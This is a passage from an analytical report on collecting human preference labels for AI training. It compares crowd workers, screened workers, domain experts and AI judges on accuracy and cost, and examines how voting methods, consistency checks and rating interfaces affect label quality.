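If raters make independent errors, a majority vote cancels many of them. Jain and colleagues' crowd workers were individually right 75.1% of the time. At that accuracy, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time with three independent raters and about 90% with five. The workers' actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right on only 80.6% of sentences.

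Two features of the raters' errors could explain this, and they have different consequences. Some sentences may be so hard that raters do little better than guess, or so misleading that most raters get them wrong. The table compares three imaginary groups of sentences. In each group, a single rater is right 75% of the time on average.

| Chance that a rater is right on each sentence | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
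|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every sentence | 75% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 95% on half the sentences, 55% on the other half | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| 90% on 70% of the sentences, 40% on the other 30% | 75% | 79% | 75% |

With five votes, hard sentences and misleading ones produce almost the same result, and both come close to what Jain and colleagues observed. The results differ with 25 votes. On sentences where raters are right 55% of the time, the majority slowly becomes more accurate as votes are added. On sentences where raters are right 40% of the time, it becomes less accurate, with a majority of five right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 right 15% of the time. A planner who can't tell which problem a dataset has could buy 25 labels each for a small set of gold items and see whether the majority improves.

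Some of the gap may come from how Jain and colleagues counted votes. Sentences received 5.5 ratings on average, so some had fewer, and ties counted as "inaccurate". Workers could also answer "unsupported" or "disputed", which the team treated as "inaccurate", or say that they couldn't confidently assess the sentence, which counted as a mistake. If the team took the most common answer before merging these categories, votes against a sentence could have been split among them. The counting rules are unlikely to explain all of the nine-point gap, but the study doesn't separate their effect from that of shared error.

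### Giving better raters more weight

A simple majority gives the best and worst rater the same vote. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each rater's accuracy from the labels alone, without a gold set, and weights the votes to match. For a choice between A and B, a simple version runs as follows:

1. Take the majority label on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of items on which they match the provisional answers.
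3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the raters who matched more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new answers until the estimates stop changing.

The weights in step 3 come from each rater's odds of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time is right nine times for every mistake, so their vote multiplies the odds of their chosen answer by 9. A rater who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If the 90% rater chooses A and two 60% raters choose B, the odds in favour of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. A therefore has an 80% chance of being right despite losing the vote two to one. The full method also allows a rater's error rate to depend on the true answer, which helps when a rater tends to pick whichever response comes second.

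All of this assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose a group has nine raters like those in the earlier example, who are all fooled on the same 30% of items and 95% accurate on the rest, plus an expert who is always right. The nine outvote the expert on the 30%, so the provisional answers to those items are wrong. In step 2 the nine each match the provisional answers 96.5% of the time and the expert only 70%, so the expert gets the lowest accuracy estimate in the group. Step 3 then reduces the expert's weight, and repeating the steps makes the wrong answers look more certain.

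Gold items help only partly. They would show that the nine raters are right 66.5% of the time and that the expert is far more accurate. But if the votes are counted as independent evidence, nine matching votes at 66.5% accuracy multiply the odds by about 480, while the vote of an expert credited with 99% accuracy multiplies them by 99. The nine therefore still outweigh the expert on every item that fools them. To correct those labels, the planner has to know which kinds of item fool the group and give the expert's answer priority on them.

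### Inferring attention from users' choices

Companies that collect labels from ordinary users can't easily insert gold questions or repeats into a user's own conversation. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose instead that the company generate the two responses each user compares with different models, one known to be stronger. A user who reads carefully should pick the stronger model's response more often than a user who clicks at random.

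They give each user an attentiveness score between 0, for clicking randomly, and 1, for choosing as the whole human population would. Suppose fully attentive users pick the stronger model 74% of the time, 24 points above chance. A user who picks it 62% of the time is 12 points above chance, half as far, and so scores 0.5. The method alternates between estimating users' scores and estimating the overall spread of scores, much as Dawid–Skene alternates between estimating answers and accuracies.

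Cai and Li tested the method only on simulated users. Attentive users' choices came from a reward model, and inattentive users' choices were random. Across four main comparisons, keeping the 80% of users who looked most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. The filtering produced no gain when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and inattentive users then looked alike.

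The careless choices were random, so the simulation provides little evidence about errors that many users share. A real user who carefully reads both responses and picks the more flattering one may get a high score if most people would do the same. The score is also unfair to someone whose questions happen to suit the weaker model. Scoring users this way can identify careless clicking, but the company still needs other evidence that the attentive users are right.

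### How many weak labels replace a good one

Accuracy also determines how many labels a developer has to buy. Count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. If p is the chance that a label is correct, the average is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is the signal that remains after the errors have cancelled some of the correct labels. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. To make up for a signal half as strong, a developer therefore needs four times as many labels, and the number needed for learning grows roughly as

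1 / (2p − 1)²

The formula gives 1.6 at 90% accuracy, 4 at 75%, 11 at 65% and 100 at 55%. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. One label at 90% accuracy is worth about seven at 65%, so an expert who costs five times as much as a crowd worker could still be cheaper. The formula is an approximation for learning a general pattern from many different pairs, and it assumes that errors are independent.

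The rule fails when raters share an error, but the formula's result does not reveal this. Suppose raters are right only 35% of the time about assertive outputs. The signal is then −0.3, which has the same square as the signal from raters who are right 65% of the time. The formula therefore gives 11 in both cases, even though the labels at 35% teach the reward model the opposite of the truth.

### What consistency can show about correctness

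Ghafouri and colleagues think that developers should ask an earlier question, whether a label records a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and raters have to answer too. The paper proposes four tests of whether a rater responds the same way when:

- the same item comes back later;
- the item has the same meaning but different wording;
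- the two outputs appear in the opposite order;
- different items involve the same value, such as privacy.

The researchers applied the repeat test to PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies out of 100. When a chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one person scored the reply 10 on one occasion, 50 on another and 100 on a third. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference, mostly because nothing in the exchange gave people a reason to change their minds. Because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency, the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

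Ghafouri and colleagues ran the rewording test on *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were deliberately chosen to be borderline. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

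Such gaps were common for the reactor pair (24.2%) and for a pair about finding weaknesses in software (22.2%), but rare for a pair about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied (5%). This fits the idea that people without technical knowledge react to wording, but the Goldman Sachs questions were also obviously harmless, so there was little room for disagreement. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some readers might find one reactor request more alarming than the other.

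Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts, which is the paper's main result. To measure inconsistency, the team grouped the prompts by theme and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They then split the raters at the median. In simulations, they drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

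The appendix gives a smaller effect than the headline figure. When the team used only the more consistent half of the raters, 17 of the 150 labels differed from those of the whole group. When they used only the less consistent half, 11 differed. The headline figure seems to add the two, which makes 28 labels, or 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters would then change only 11.3% of the labels, which is still a lot for a safety dataset.

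It is also unclear whether the changed labels were better. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, but there is no gold label to show which half was closer to the truth, and for borderline prompts there may be no correct label. The measure could also penalise good judgement, because a person who carefully separates mild requests about privacy from serious ones will give varied ratings within that theme and so may look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

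Repeating identical pairs avoids that problem and, where a right answer exists, gives a minimum error rate. If a rater changes their choice on 20% of repeated pairs, one of the two choices must be wrong each time, so at least 10% of their labels across all the repeated pairs are wrong. But perfect consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, since a person can apply the wrong criterion every time. In the painkiller example, a rater who doesn't know about the interaction may choose the reassuring answer in both sessions, in either order and under any wording of the question, and only a gold label would reveal the mistake.

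## Choosing between crowd workers, screened workers and domain experts

When raters are inaccurate, the simplest remedy is to hire different ones. Crowd workers from open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk are usually the cheapest. A planner can also screen crowd workers by testing many and keeping the few who pass, or hire domain experts, such as pharmacists for questions about drugs. Experts usually judge more accurately, and the extra cost per usable label can be smaller than you would expect from their hourly rates. Screening is cheap and removes careless workers, but there is much less evidence that it finds accurate ones.

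### Crowd workers and teachers on the same stories

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowd workers and English teachers rate the same stories. They paired each of 200 story prompts from a Reddit forum with one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The table gives the average scores for coherence and relevance.

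| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers who saw both together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, who rated the two kinds a week apart | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Crowd workers who saw only one kind of story could not reliably tell GPT-2's stories from human ones. The first row gives ranges because workers rated the human stories on three different days. On the third day, those stories scored 3.46 for relevance, against 3.44 for GPT-2's. The teachers saw a large difference, because many GPT-2 stories soon drifted from the prompt. Neither group saw much difference in grammar, which GPT-2 generally got right.

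Part of the teachers' advantage came from the study's design. The same three teachers rated all 400 stories, and they said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale. Each crowd experiment used new workers, most of whom rated only one or two stories. When crowd workers saw both stories together, they too scored GPT-2 lower on everything except grammar. This version of the task is the closest to preference labelling, which always shows two outputs. On relevance, the crowd workers' scores for the human and GPT-2 stories still differed by less than the teachers' did (0.79 points against 1.28). Telling a person's story from GPT-2's is also easier than choosing between two answers from a current model.

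Mechanical Turk lets employers filter workers by their record, and Karpinska and colleagues tested how much this improves agreement between raters. The strictest of their four main settings admitted only workers in English-speaking countries with at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Agreement on relevance, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.13 without filters to 0.27 with all of them. But when they repeated the fully filtered task on two other days, alpha was 0.02 and 0.26. The gain from filtering was smaller than the difference between two batches of workers who passed the same filters. A minimum approval rate excludes hardly anyone, because employers seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or higher.

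The difference between repeats could also have changed a study's conclusion. GPT-2's stories averaged 3.94 for grammar, and the human stories averaged 4.00 on the first day but 3.86 on the second. A researcher who had collected only the second day's ratings might have reported that the model wrote more grammatically than people. Different workers rated the stories each day, so the experiment can't show whether the day itself mattered, but it does show that one batch of crowd ratings is weak evidence for a small difference.

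Many workers also rated stories too quickly to have read them carefully. The platform's timer overstates how long they spent, because workers can accept several tasks at once and leave them open. One worker who appeared to spend 360 seconds per story took 22 on average, with a median of 13. Workers whose median was under 40 seconds gave 42% of the ratings on average, and 72% in one experiment. Excluding them raised the second day's coherence score for human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38.

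The teachers' average time rose from 70 seconds for a human story to 87 for one by GPT-2, partly because they didn't know that a machine had written it and tried to work out what the author meant. Crowd workers' average time fell from 135 seconds to 92. Breaks between tasks can inflate the crowd workers' averages, so the longer times aren't evidence that they read more carefully than the teachers.

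The difference in cost was small. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 (24 cents per rating) on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 (31 cents) from the teachers, whom the researchers knew personally, and $262.50 (44 cents) from certified teachers on the freelance site Upwork. The Upwork teachers took about a week to rate both sets of stories and also rated GPT-2 lower. If a planner discards 42% of the crowd's ratings as too fast, the rest cost 41 cents each, more than the first group of teachers charged. But the teachers earned around $20 an hour, so the premium for doctors would probably be larger.

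### Professional translators and the crowd

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues that covered 11 languages. Crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, and changed very little when given the chance to edit them. Castilho and colleagues argued that people without translation training may not notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable than another.

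WMT, the main conference on machine translation, long relied on crowd workers for its yearly evaluation. In 2019 they supplied 487,674 judgements, but *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that only 224,046 came from workers who passed quality control. The 2019 evaluation led to claims that some systems had matched or surpassed human translators.

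*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared such crowd ratings with those of professional translators, who marked individual errors in WMT's 2020 Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations. The crowd's scores correlated weakly with the professionals' and ranked the translation systems quite differently. A developer who used the crowd's ranking could therefore have chosen the wrong system.

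The professionals' advantage also depended on their task. When they marked errors, they found a large quality gap between human and machine translations. Simpler rating methods did not show that gap, even when professionals used them. Asking experts for a quick overall score can therefore waste much of what they know.

### Screening workers before they start

A planner can improve crowd data by selecting and training workers before labelling, or by filtering their work afterwards. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015) reports a large controlled experiment on Mechanical Turk that tested both kinds of strategy. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) describes recruiting workers to judge summaries, and gives the most detailed figures on the cost of screening and the number of workers who pass.

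They began with 200 workers in the United States who had over 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers went through two steps:

1. In the qualification task, workers studied definitions and examples of six criteria, such as whether everything in a summary also appears in the article. They then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared their answers with their own. An attention check eliminated 62 workers. Only 26 made at most one mistake and went on.
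2. In the endurance task, workers scored 40 summaries for how well they captured the important information, which took about an hour. Twelve workers finished, or 6% of those who started.

The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who passed. The paper lists hourly pay of $2 for the qualification task and $7.50 for the endurance task, so better wages would raise the cost. If each worker who passed then produced 500 labels, even three times that cost would add only about 26 cents per label.

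Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 workers a new task: scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight finished within a week, and their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had not gone through the screening.

Filtering those 276 workers after they had labeled the tasks worked less well. Keeping only workers who had done at least three tasks and spent long enough to read them left agreement almost unchanged. A statistical method similar to Dawid and Skene's raised alpha to 0.380 by discarding four-fifths of the workers. A stricter threshold raised alpha to 0.754 but left only 18 of the 30 tasks with any labels. Screening workers first avoids paying for labels that are later discarded.

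But the screened workers' agreement with one another was little evidence that they were right. On 50 sampled questions, their scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. The experts were also an imperfect standard because they often disagreed among themselves, with an alpha of 0.52. Zhang and colleagues had expected a higher correlation and recommend that screening also test whether workers' answers are correct.

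The screening tested correctness on only three summaries, and its longer second step mainly tested whether workers would keep going. It could therefore remove careless workers without identifying those who notice subtle errors. A planner who wants accurate raters should screen them with gold items that tend to fool people. For the painkiller question, these would be pairs in which the more reassuring answer is wrong.

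### What experts earn and how they work

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests how well AI models judge answers about images. Its raters had to check college-level work in 30 subjects, from the humanities to medicine, so researchers at Meta hired experts through the data firm Surge AI at $250 an hour and had three people judge each item. In the college subjects and in mathematics, the experts checked the reasoning behind answers already known to be correct. The team removed about 40% of those answers because their reasoning was flawed, which an automatic check of the final answer would have missed.

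Some experts cost less. The Swedish business site Dagens PS (2026), in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, collected figures from Mercor, a firm that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor reports average pay of $111 an hour on its site, and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. It puts the average for all AI trainers at $31, based on data it compiled from job sites. All these figures come from Mercor, which benefits when its offers look generous.

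Supply may be a bigger problem than price. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that the company has over 100,000 experts in its network and that AI developers want three to four times as much work as it can supply. Mercor profits from the impression that experts are scarce, but if he is roughly right, a planner who can afford suitable experts may still have to wait for them.

Advertised pay also differs from what workers receive. Dagens PS reports complaints about unpaid tests and an account closed with $3,000 still owed. In 2026 the Turkish news site bianet interviewed a communications specialist who worked for a leading AI developer through one of these firms. The client sharply cut the time allowed per task, and the firm withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. She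 also described rubrics that kept changing and team leaders who rarely answered questions.

One worker's account can't show how common such conditions are, but there are signs of wider trouble. Scale AI, another large data firm, agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time. For preference data, the time limits matter most, because a pharmacist who loses pay for checking a reference has a reason to judge by tone, as an untrained rater would. A planner who buys expert labels from a firm should ask how long raters get per item, whether they are still paid if they take longer, and how many of them leave.

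### A worked budget

Suppose a planner has $10,000 to spend on either general raters, who are right 65% of the time and cost $31 an hour, or experts, who are right 90% of the time and cost $111 an hour. The hourly rates are Mercor's averages, and the accuracies are assumptions. Assume also that each comparison takes ten minutes and that there are no recruitment or platform fees.

| | General raters | Experts |
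|---|---|---|
| Hours that $10,000 buys | 323 | 90 |
| Labels | 1,935 | 540 |
| Cost per label | $5.17 | $18.50 |
| Equivalent number of error-free labels | 174 | 346 |

The last row multiplies the number of labels by (2p − 1)², which measures how informative a label is at accuracy p when errors are independent. Experts' labels cost 3.6 times as much, but the same budget spent on them still buys twice as much information.

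The advantage depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them, and a figure above 1 means experts give more information for the money.

| Change to the example | Information per dollar, experts relative to general raters |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Experts are right 80% of the time | 1.1 |
| Experts need 20 minutes per comparison | 1.0 |
| General raters earn $14 an hour | 0.9 |
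| Experts earn $250 an hour | 0.9 |
| Screening raises general raters to 75% | 0.7 |

Crowd workers often earn less than $31 an hour. Karpinska and colleagues aimed to pay theirs at least $14 an hour, and at that rate experts no longer offer better value for money. Screening has the largest effect in the table. General raters need only about 71% accuracy to match the experts' value for money, but the evidence so far shows only that screening improves agreement, not whether it raises accuracy by that much.

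Experts have a clearer advantage when each label has to be right, as in a gold set. Reaching 90% accuracy by majority vote would take 17 independent raters who are each right 65% of the time. Their labels would cost about $88 per item, compared with $18.50 for one expert.

That calculation overstates the benefit of voting if the raters share errors. Suppose the same general raters are right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the items and 35% of the time on the other third, where the wrong answer sounds more confident. Their average is still 65%. A majority vote of 17 raters is then almost always right on the first kind of item but right only 10% of the time on the second, for an overall accuracy of about 70%. The vote costs $88 per item and still gets nearly all of the second kind wrong. If experts recognise those mistakes, their labels are worth buying for that third of the items, even at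 $250 an hour.

### Where experts fall short

Experts disagree, even on questions that have a right answer. In early trials, the raters whom Yasunaga and colleagues hired agreed unanimously on whether an answer was correct in only 61% of cases. The researchers then told them to focus on major errors and omissions and to ignore doubtful details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Unanimous agreement then rose to 75%, which still limits the raters' average accuracy to about 92%.

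The English teachers disagreed even more, with an alpha of only 0.17 on the coherence of GPT-2's stories. Karpinska and colleagues had two of them meet to discuss 60 stories on which they had differed most. The two teachers first rescored the stories without seeing their earlier scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating because of a simple lapse. Other disagreements arose because one teacher lacked some general knowledge or because the two treated slang differently. The teachers reached agreement through discussion on 80% of the stories on which they still differed, and the remaining disagreements were due to how strict each teacher was.

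A single expert's label should therefore not count as a gold label. Two experts who label separately and then discuss their differences can correct lapses and share missing facts, which a simple vote can't do. This process more than doubles the cost per item, so a planner may want to reserve it for the gold set and the pairs that matter most.

Expertise is also narrow. A pharmacist who reliably chooses output B for the painkiller question may be no better than anyone else at judging a prompt on tax law. Meta's benchmark needed separate experts for each of its 30 subjects, and a general chatbot receives questions in far more fields. Someone has to sort the prompts by subject first, and a sorting error sends a question to an expert who can't judge it.

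In some fields, models can now do work that would take an expert a long time. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and gets an answer in half an hour. He may still be able to check the answer, but that may take hours, and fewer people can do it as the problems get harder.

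### Whether AI raters already beat non-experts

If experts are scarce and crowd workers are unreliable, an AI model could replace the crowd. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and automatic measures of quality already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best human labels can improve them further. On this view, money spent on ordinary crowd labels is largely wasted.

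In both translation and summarisation, some automatic measures have agreed with experts better than crowd workers have. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, many automatic measures already matched the professional translators better than crowd workers did. In summarisation, Zhang and colleagues also scored their 50 sampled questions with OpenAI's models. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', while none of the three groups of crowd workers got above 0.10. The intervals were wide (0.41 to 0.96 for GPT-4), but these results still seriously challenge the value of unspecialised labels.

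Gehrmann's own experiment is harder to interpret. He asked language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they came from. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, but no model he tested matched the human labels more than about 74% of the time. The human raters agreed with each other on 73% of items. The models may have made the same mistakes, or they may have been right where the human labels were wrong, and nobody can tell which without better gold labels.

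Studies in expert fields give more reason for caution. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Two OpenAI models answered each question. Ten dietitians chose the better answer to each diet question, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. GPT-4 and ten people without special training in each field also compared the same pairs of answers.

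| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| AI judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| AI judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| AI judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |

The AI judge agreed with lay people more often than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. In a written explanation, one psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. The AI judge often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much information could confuse or distress a patient.

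The numbers are less reliable than the explanations. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay people and experts. But the judge's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if each group had one combined answer to each of 25 questions. The gap between 80% and 64% would then be only four questions, and experts and lay people would have preferred opposite answers on at least four of the 25 diet questions and five of the mental health ones. Experts agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time, so no judge could have matched all of them.

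Lay people's choices still have some value here because they have to understand the advice. A dietitian can judge whether a meal plan is safe for someone with diabetes, and a person without training can judge whether the instructions are easy to follow. A developer who needs both judgements should ask each group for the one it can make.

In a larger test, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' labels with experts' consensus labels on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. With a plain prompt, the four standard models agreed with the expert labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. Agreement was 84% to 87% on one legal dataset but only 43% to 47% on the other. Two models that reason at length before answering were significantly better in only a few comparisons.

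Neither study directly contradicts Gehrmann's claim, because he compares AI with non-experts, while these studies measure how far AI falls short of experts. Tseng and colleagues deliberately left out crowd workers, who might have done worse than the models. The models in both studies are old, and the best models of 2026 would probably do better. The studies do challenge the idea that an AI judge can replace experts because it agrees well with ordinary raters. That agreement doesn't show that the AI can judge as experts do if it and the raters both prefer the reassuring answer about ibuprofen.

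A planner can run a pilot to decide which raters to use for a particular task. At the rates in the budget example, labeling 200 pairs costs $7,400 with two experts per pair and about $1,030 with one crowd worker per pair. An AI judge can label the same pairs for very little. Once the experts have discussed the pairs they disagree on, the planner can use their answers to check how often the crowd and the AI are wrong, and on which subjects. If the AI matches the experts as well as the crowd does, the planner can drop the crowd and spend the money on experts for the subjects where the AI fails.

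## Designing the comparison so that raters judge better

Raters may misjudge answers even when they know enough to spot the errors, because they skim two long answers, forget which one made which claim, or have no way to say that they can't tell. Whoever designs the comparison can reduce these mistakes without hiring new raters by changing the rating screen, the question, the time limit, and how raters are paid. These changes can help raters use the knowledge they have, though they don't add to it.

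### Splitting long outputs into claims

The usual screen shows a prompt and two complete outputs, so a rater has to remember what the first one claimed while reading the second. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, describe an interface that does part of this work in three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks each sentence into single claims, reusing the original words where it can. A sentence about someone who wrote and directed two films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing.
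2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation, and the screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey.
3. The system draws links between similar claims in the two outputs and labels each link with a keyword.

Raters can still read the original outputs, and they can hide the claims or sort them by relevance. For the painkiller question, the interface would probably link A's claim that ibuprofen is fine to B's claim that it can harm the kidneys. A rater who had skimmed both answers would notice the contradiction, but would still need to know which claim is true.

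Shi and colleagues tested DxHF with 160 native English speakers on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person judged five pairs in a plain side-by-side view and five in DxHF. Accuracy was 61.6% in the plain view and 66.3% in DxHF (p = 0.03), and people took an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with DxHF.

A label at 66.3% accuracy carries about twice as much information as one at 61.6%, by the formula (2p − 1)². If errors are independent, DxHF would therefore be worth the extra time on any pair that normally takes more than about 18 seconds. But the study used only ten pairs, so the gain may not be the same with other material.

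The DxHF study measured accuracy as agreement with the choices recorded in Anthropic's public preference dataset, where crowd workers had picked the more helpful reply. DxHF increased participants' agreement with those choices, but nobody checked whether the replies they chose were true. Sharma and colleagues found that labels in the same dataset favour replies that match the user's beliefs. If DxHF made such a match easier to notice, the resulting bias could have counted as an improvement in accuracy.

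The researchers also removed pairs that needed specialist knowledge, including one about how a rock turns into a crystal. The study therefore tested whether DxHF helps people compare answers they can already understand, and it provides no evidence about questions like the painkiller one.

The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 participants who rated their certainty below 5 out of 5. This fits a simulation in which a language model stood in for the raters. Splitting outputs into claims helped most when the simulated raters chose almost at random, and the benefit levelled off as they became more consistent. But participants reported their certainty after judging, so the interface may have changed how certain they felt.

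A follow-up study with 36 people compared the full interface with versions that lacked the links or the grey shading. Participants rated the full version most useful. They judged correctly 66.7% of the time with it, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the shading. Each version received 108 judgements, so the differences are one and four judgements, too few to show which feature matters.

DxHF also has two weaknesses that a planner should test for. First, it doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, because these depend on the whole text, and one participant warned that the claims could mislead someone who hadn't also read the full answers. Second, the same model's scores determine what every rater sees emphasised. If the model scores the kidney warning as barely relevant, all the raters see it in pale grey, so the interface introduces an error that they share.

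### Asking for work before the choice

Raters can mark the good and bad parts of the outputs themselves, instead of relying on a model to divide the outputs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose between two outputs. The outputs answered difficult questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, evidently because raters spent most of their time reading.

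Raters marked 4.7 bad passages per output and 0.5 good ones. CH-Wang and colleagues then asked the model that had written each output to fix its bad passages one at a time, from left to right. They paired each new version with the one before it and treated the newer version as the preferred one, so an output with five bad passages gave five preference pairs.

The team trained copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different kinds of pairs. Four people compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts, and the team turned these choices into Elo ratings.

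| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Raters' choices between two outputs | 277 | 1465 |
| Original output against the fully rewritten one | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version against the next | 1,303 | 1634 |

The last model beat the one trained on ordinary choices by 169 points on the usual Elo scale, so people would prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be tiny. Training only on the original and final versions did almost as well, so the intermediate versions added little.

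The better results came from the rewrites, so they don't show whether marking passages made the raters' own choices more accurate. The method also treats every rewrite as an improvement. If a rater marks the kidney warning as needlessly alarming, the model may soften or remove it, and the training data will label the worse answer as the better one. A planner who uses this method should have someone check a sample of the rewrites against the originals.

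Marks are also a poor way to tell who read carefully. When four raters marked the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which output was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the raters may have noticed different faults, since nobody asked them to mark every one.

Questions with a checkable answer are more useful for that purpose. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies with Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) had crowd workers rate Wikipedia articles. The ratings came closer to those of experienced editors when workers first had to answer factual questions, such as how many references an article had. For the painkiller question, a planner could ask which side effects each answer mentions. Raters can't easily fake this without reading the answers, and those who do read them will at least have noticed the kidney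 warning before choosing.

### One output at a time or two together

Developers also expect raters to disagree less about pairwise choices than about single ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. They trained 33 graduate students for an hour and had each judge the same items in both formats at different times. Students rated single outputs from 1 to 5 in one format, and in the other they chose between two outputs or said they had no preference, and recorded how large the difference was. Two students judged each item.

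The researchers also converted the single ratings into preferences by checking which output had scored higher.

| Measure of agreement between two students | Single ratings | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the full scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference, including "no preference" | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa for preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |

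Neither format was clearly better, but their labels weren't interchangeable. A given student expressed the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, and opposite preferences 12% of the time. Only about a quarter of the items that students strongly disputed in one format were also strongly disputed in the other. A planner who drops "ambiguous" items because raters disagreed may therefore be removing items that raters would not have disputed in the other format.

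Dsouza and Kovatchev had no gold labels, so their study can't show which format produces more accurate labels. They also deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably increased disagreement in both formats.

In Karpinska and colleagues' study, by contrast, seeing both stories together helped crowd workers notice GPT-2's weaknesses. Most of those workers had rated only one or two stories, whereas the students each rated 80 outputs after training. Comparison may therefore help most when raters are new to the task.

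Single ratings can show that two answers are both dangerous, because a rater can give each a 1. A pairwise label records only which is less bad, and agreement figures don't capture this difference. To get both kinds of information, raters can be asked to choose the better answer and then say whether it is acceptable.

### Ties and "cannot judge"

In the pairwise format, the students answered "no preference" 20% of the time. Many projects don't allow that answer, so some of their labels probably come from raters who saw no difference.

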